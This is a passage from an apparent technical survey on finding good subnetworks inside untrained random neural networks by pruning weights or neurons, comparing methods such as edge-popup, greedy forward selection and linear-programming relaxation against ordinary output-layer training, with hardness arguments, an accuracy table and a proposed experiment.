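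average of y² − 2 Σᵢ bᵢpᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ bᵢbⱼqᵢⱼ,

where pᵢ is the average of aᵢ(x)y and qᵢⱼ is the average of aᵢ(x)aⱼ(x). The first sum rewards neurons that agree with the answers, and the second penalizes pairs that do the same work twice. Because of the pairs, a neuron that is useful alone may be useless once others are in place.

*Quantum Neuron Selection* (Whitaker, 2022) proposes using quantum computers for a similar search, although its method deletes single weights rather than whole neurons. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs a number of steps that is roughly the square root of the number of candidates. Searching the 2³⁰⁰ subsets of 300 neurons would still take about 10⁴⁵ steps, unless a large share of the subsets are good enough.

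### Which of these problems are hard?

Malach and colleagues prove that pruning is computationally hard, but their proof covers only the removal of individual weights. They show that for any given two-layer network, a random three-layer network contains a weight-subnetwork close to it. An efficient algorithm for finding the best weight-subnetwork would therefore find a network about as good as the best two-layer network. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do that for every data distribution.

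The argument does not hold for pruning neurons in one hidden layer. Neuron-subnetworks can approximate random-features models but not two-layer networks in general, and convex training finds good random-features models efficiently. So when the layer is wide enough, it is easy to get close to the loss of a smaller trained model.

Finding the exact best subset of neurons at a fixed width is hard, even with one training example, if an adversary can choose the neurons' weights. Each neuron then contributes a single number, and deciding whether some subset adds up exactly to y is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. This doesn't settle the case of random weights, where an adversary can choose the data but not the neurons. The hardness result also relies on high precision. If only 100 different totals matter per example, a table of reachable totals solves the problem quickly for one example,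 but for ten examples the table needs 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ entries.

In *Optimal Neuron Selection*, Whitley, Tinós and Chicano reduce the number of trials needed to find good neurons by limiting which neurons interact. Their network has a random recurrent part, a layer of N random neurons that learning can switch on or off, and N output neurons that each read only a few of the switchable neurons. All the weights stay random. If each output neuron reads four switchable neurons, those four have 2⁴ = 16 possible settings, so 20 output neurons require 320 trials, even though the 20 switches can be set in about a million ways. Learning then means choosing the switch settings with the best total score.

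When each output neuron takes input from adjacent switchable neurons, dynamic programming finds the exact optimum in polynomial time. It works along the row, storing only the best score for each setting of the last few switches. The general problem is NP-hard when the connections are random. This method doesn't work efficiently for an ordinary hidden layer, because a single output takes input from every neuron and every pair can interact. Whitley and colleagues tested their network on balancing two poles on a cart without velocity information, and report that it learned quickly and generalized well.

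### Letting neurons be partly deleted

A standard way around a 0-or-1 choice is to allow every value in between. The loss is then convex in b, so the poor local minima disappear. A calculation shows that few neurons end up in between:

1. Suppose the layer is wide enough that some b with entries between 0 and 1 fits all N answers exactly, once the scale factor c multiplies the output.
2. The vectors b that do so form a region with flat sides, and linear programming finds one of its corners in polynomial time.
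3. There are only N equations to satisfy, so at a corner at most N entries of b lie strictly between 0 and 1. With 100 examples and 10,000 neurons, at least 9,900 neurons are already fully kept or fully deleted.
4. Keep each remaining neuron with probability bᵢ. A ReLU neuron contributes at most 1 before scaling, so this changes the output at any example by a random amount with a standard deviation of at most c√N/2, or 5c here.

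For a fixed dataset, c can shrink like 1/k as the layer widens. The rounding error therefore falls like 1/k, while the error from choosing neurons separately falls like 1/√k.

Multiplying uᵢ by a number between 0 and 1 is the same as choosing an output weight between zero and its random value, so steps 1 and 2 again train the output layer, under an unusual constraint.

### Adding one neuron at a time

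Greedy forward selection needs no trained output weights. The search in *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist* (Ye, Gong and colleagues, 2020) starts from an empty network. At each step, it tries every neuron in the wide network and adds the one that gives the lowest loss. The output is the average of the chosen neurons' contributions, so each pick is scaled by 1/r, where r is the number of picks.

Ye and colleagues prove two rates for squared loss:

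- The loss after r picks exceeds that of the best weighted average of all the neurons by at most a constant times 1/r.
- If some weighted average fits every answer exactly, and could still do so after any small change to the answers, the loss is at most a constant times 1/r².

The faster rate comes from errors that cancel. Let e be the total error so far, which is r times the difference between the answers and the current average, viewed as a vector with one entry per example. Since the answers could move a distance γ in any direction and still have an exact fit, some neuron pushes e back by at least γ. If D is the largest distance between two neurons' outputs, one pick changes the squared length of e from ‖e‖² to at most

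‖e‖² − 2γ‖e‖ + D².

Whenever ‖e‖ exceeds D²/(2γ), adding another neuron shrinks it. The total error therefore stays bounded no matter how many neurons the search adds, so the average error falls like 1/r.

The faster rate also holds for random networks that are wide enough, though Ye and colleagues don't say how wide. Their condition fails for ReLU networks with the weights and inputs that Malach and colleagues assume. Each neuron in these networks contributes between −1 and 1, so an average of contributions can reach labels of ±1 only at the edge of its range, which leaves no room for changes. Multiplying all contributions by a large enough fixed factor removes this problem.

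A more important difference is that the search may pick the same neuron repeatedly. Suppose two neurons contribute 1 and 0 on the only example and the answer is 0.6. The first five picks give averages of 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.6. The search has then chosen the first neuron three times and the second twice, which is equivalent to giving them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. *How much pre-training is enough to discover a good subnetwork?* (2021) acknowledges that repeating a neuron is equivalent to changing its output weight and could count as a form of training. The result is therefore not a neuron-subnetwork in the sense of the equivalence theorem.

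Forward selection sometimes has to pick a neuron more than once to reach zero loss. Ye and colleagues construct a case with 43 neurons and two examples in which it reaches zero loss by picking one neuron four times and another once. Trying the possible combinations shows that without repeats, the squared error summed over the two examples can't fall below about 0.029. Ye and colleagues use this case to argue against backward elimination, which starts from the full network and deletes the least useful neuron at each step. Backward elimination can't repeat a neuron, and it has no guarantee like the two above.

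Greedy selection can take less computation than training the same layer. With 10,000 neurons, 1,000 examples and 100 picks, selection takes about a billion multiplications once the features are in a table, while an exact least-squares fit of all the output weights takes about ten billion. But Ye and colleagues report accuracy only for networks trained before pruning, so their results don't show how well the method works on random ones.

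### Learning which weights to keep

The best-known searches use gradient descent, as ordinary training does. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou and colleagues give every connection a score and use a smooth function to convert it into a probability of keeping the connection. Each training step draws a random mask from these probabilities and adjusts the scores, while the weights keep their random values.

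They also made masks without a separate search, by keeping the connections whose weights became large in ordinary training without changing sign. Applying these masks to the original random weights gave about 80% accuracy on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Like the procedure of Malach and colleagues, this approach prunes after training.

Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that random masks make the search unstable, since a large network almost never draws the same subnetwork twice. Their algorithm, edge-popup, keeps a fixed percentage of the connections in each layer, always those with the highest scores. If a connection runs from neuron i to neuron j, its score changes at each step by a small multiple of

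−(slope of the loss with respect to the input of j) × (weight) × (output of i).

The score rises if the connection would push the input of j in the direction that lowers the loss. Deleted connections also get these updates, so they can return later.

If the same algorithm were run on the neurons of a single hidden layer, the score of neuron i would change in proportion to the average of −(g̃(x) − y)uᵢσ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩). Apart from the constant uᵢ, this is the slope that gradient descent uses to train the output weight, so a step of the search takes as much computation as a step of training. Edge-popup has the same drawback on large networks. In the largest network Ramanujan and colleagues tried, it adjusts about 69 million scores, one per weight, over 100 passes through the data.

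### Accuracy after deleting single weights

The table gives results from both groups. In every row, the search deleted individual weights. The last column shows results for the same network with all its weights trained.

| Dataset | Network | Weights kept | Pruned, untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected, two hidden layers | 11–93% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 convolutional layers | 11–93% | 66.3% | 69.2% |
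| CIFAR-10 | 4 convolutional layers | 11–93% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 convolutional layers | 11–93% | 76.5% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 30% | 68.6% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet | Wide ResNet-50 | 30% | 73.3% | 78.1% |

The first four rows are from Zhou and colleagues, who report the best accuracy over all the shares they tried. Later papers quote 65.4% on CIFAR-10 for their method, but that figure is for an earlier version. The newer version multiplies each layer's weights by the ratio of all connections to kept connections, which raised the accuracy of the six-layer network from 65.3% to 76.3%. In a ReLU network without biases, this scaling can't change which class gets the highest output, so the gain must come from an easier search rather than from better subnetworks being available.

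On ImageNet, the pruned Wide ResNet-50, with 20.6 million weights left, matches the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million. People usually cite this comparison, but the pruned network is still 4.8 percentage points less accurate than a trained Wide ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, however, Ramanujan and colleagues found that a widened six-layer network with half its weights deleted did as well as the same network after training. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) still cites the Wide ResNet-50 result as the main demonstration of untrained subnetworks.

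These networks' random weights are also unusual in that all the weights in a layer have the same absolute value and only their signs are random. With normally distributed weights, accuracy falls from 73.3% to 68.0% for the Wide ResNet-50 and from 68.6% to 61.7% for the ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, uniformly distributed weights, which Malach and colleagues assume, do much worse than either constant-magnitude or normally distributed weights.

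Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was highest when the search kept 30 to 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by the number of available subnetworks, which is largest when the search keeps half the weights. Keeping nearly all of the weights leaves the output almost as random as it was before pruning.

### Accuracy after deleting whole neurons

Measurements for whole neurons are much rarer. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) trained a mask over the neurons of an untrained network and reached 91.9% accuracy on MNIST. They reached 93.4% by training only the hidden neurons' biases instead.

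Training biases should work at least as well as training a mask, because a sufficiently negative bias makes a ReLU neuron output zero on every input in the dataset, which is the same as deleting it. Smaller changes to the bias move the point where the neuron starts to activate. Williams and colleagues also trained only the biases of a network with one hidden layer of 32,000 neurons on seven image-classification tasks, using the same random weights for every task. On most tasks, it was nearly as accurate as a fully trained network of the same size, with about 32,000 trained parameters instead of 25 million.

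Williams and colleagues' theorem also covers neuron pruning, but it gives no practical way to find the neurons. The proof assumes a random layer wide enough to contain a close match for every neuron of a trained network, where a match must be close in every weight and the bias. A hidden neuron in an MNIST network has 784 input weights, a bias and ten output weights. If each must fall in a window covering a tenth of its range, a random neuron matches a given trained neuron with probability 10⁻⁷⁹⁵. Williams and colleagues note that they needed far fewer neurons in their experiments than expected from the proof.

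The 91.9% is lower than the 95.1% that Sun and colleagues measured for 2,000 random ReLU neurons with trained output weights, but the two experiments used different networks, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of pruning. Having ten classes also favors training, because training can set each hidden neuron's ten output weights separately, while pruning must keep or delete all ten together. With 2,000 neurons, training adjusts 20,000 numbers and pruning makes 2,000 yes-or-no choices.

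*Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (2026) continued the theoretical work on pruning whole neurons. It gives bounds on how wide the random network must be, but not on the pruned network's accuracy on datasets.

### Refitting the output weights after selection

Several methods delete random neurons and then retrain the output weights of the survivors. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *SHRIMP*, designed one for functions that are sums of terms with only a few input coordinates each. It works as follows:

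1. Choose a small number q, and draw several random features for every set of q input coordinates. With ten coordinates and q = 2 there are 45 pairs, so 20 features per pair gives 900 features.
2. Fit the output weights. If many sets of weights fit the data equally well, take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
3. Delete a fixed share of the features, those with the smallest output weights in absolute value, and refit the rest. Deleting 20% per round leaves about 97 of the 900 features after ten rounds.
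4. Of all the models produced along the way, keep the one that does best on separate validation data.

Xie and colleagues report that their test accuracy on such functions matches or exceeds that of other methods. The surviving features can also show which input coordinates matter.

Pruned extreme learning machines follow the same pattern. "Extreme learning machine" is another name for a random-features model fitted by least squares. The pruned versions rank the hidden neurons by usefulness, delete the lowest-ranked ones and refit the output weights.

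Refitting the output weights after pruning makes their original random values irrelevant. In the earlier example with four hidden neurons and the target y = p, pruning alone left an error of at least 0.23, and refitting the two surviving output weights removes it. No extra width is necessary, because the selected neurons no longer need to start with suitable output weights.

Pruning neurons and then refitting the output weights gives an ordinary random-features model with fewer neurons. It can't fit the training data better than the full layer with its best output weights, but it may be more accurate on new inputs and will run faster. Good results from such methods are evidence about choosing features, but they don't show that a subnetwork of neurons with untrained weights would do well.

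### A direct comparison at equal width

None of these figures compares neuron pruning with output-layer training on the same random layer. The experiment would be cheap. A two-class task, such as telling odd MNIST digits from even ones, needs only one output and so removes the advantage that training gets from having ten. For each width from 250 to 32,000, doubling each time, one would draw several random layers with output weights between −1 and 1 and measure test accuracy in four ways:

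- with all the output weights trained;
- with neurons deleted and nothing retrained, using learned scores, greedy selection without repeats, and rounded linear programming;
- with the same survivors and refitted output weights;
- with the same number of neurons deleted at random.

The first two measurements give the gap at equal width. They also show how many times wider the pruned network must start to match the accuracy of a trained one, and whether that ratio stays constant or grows with the size of the trained model. The third measures how much accuracy the pruned network loses because its output weights are random, and the fourth checks that the search does better than chance.

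A poor result for pruning could mean either that no good subnetwork exists or that the search missed it. Testing small layers can show which is true. A layer of 25 neurons has only about 34 million subsets, so a computer can check them all and compare the best one with the subset each search found.
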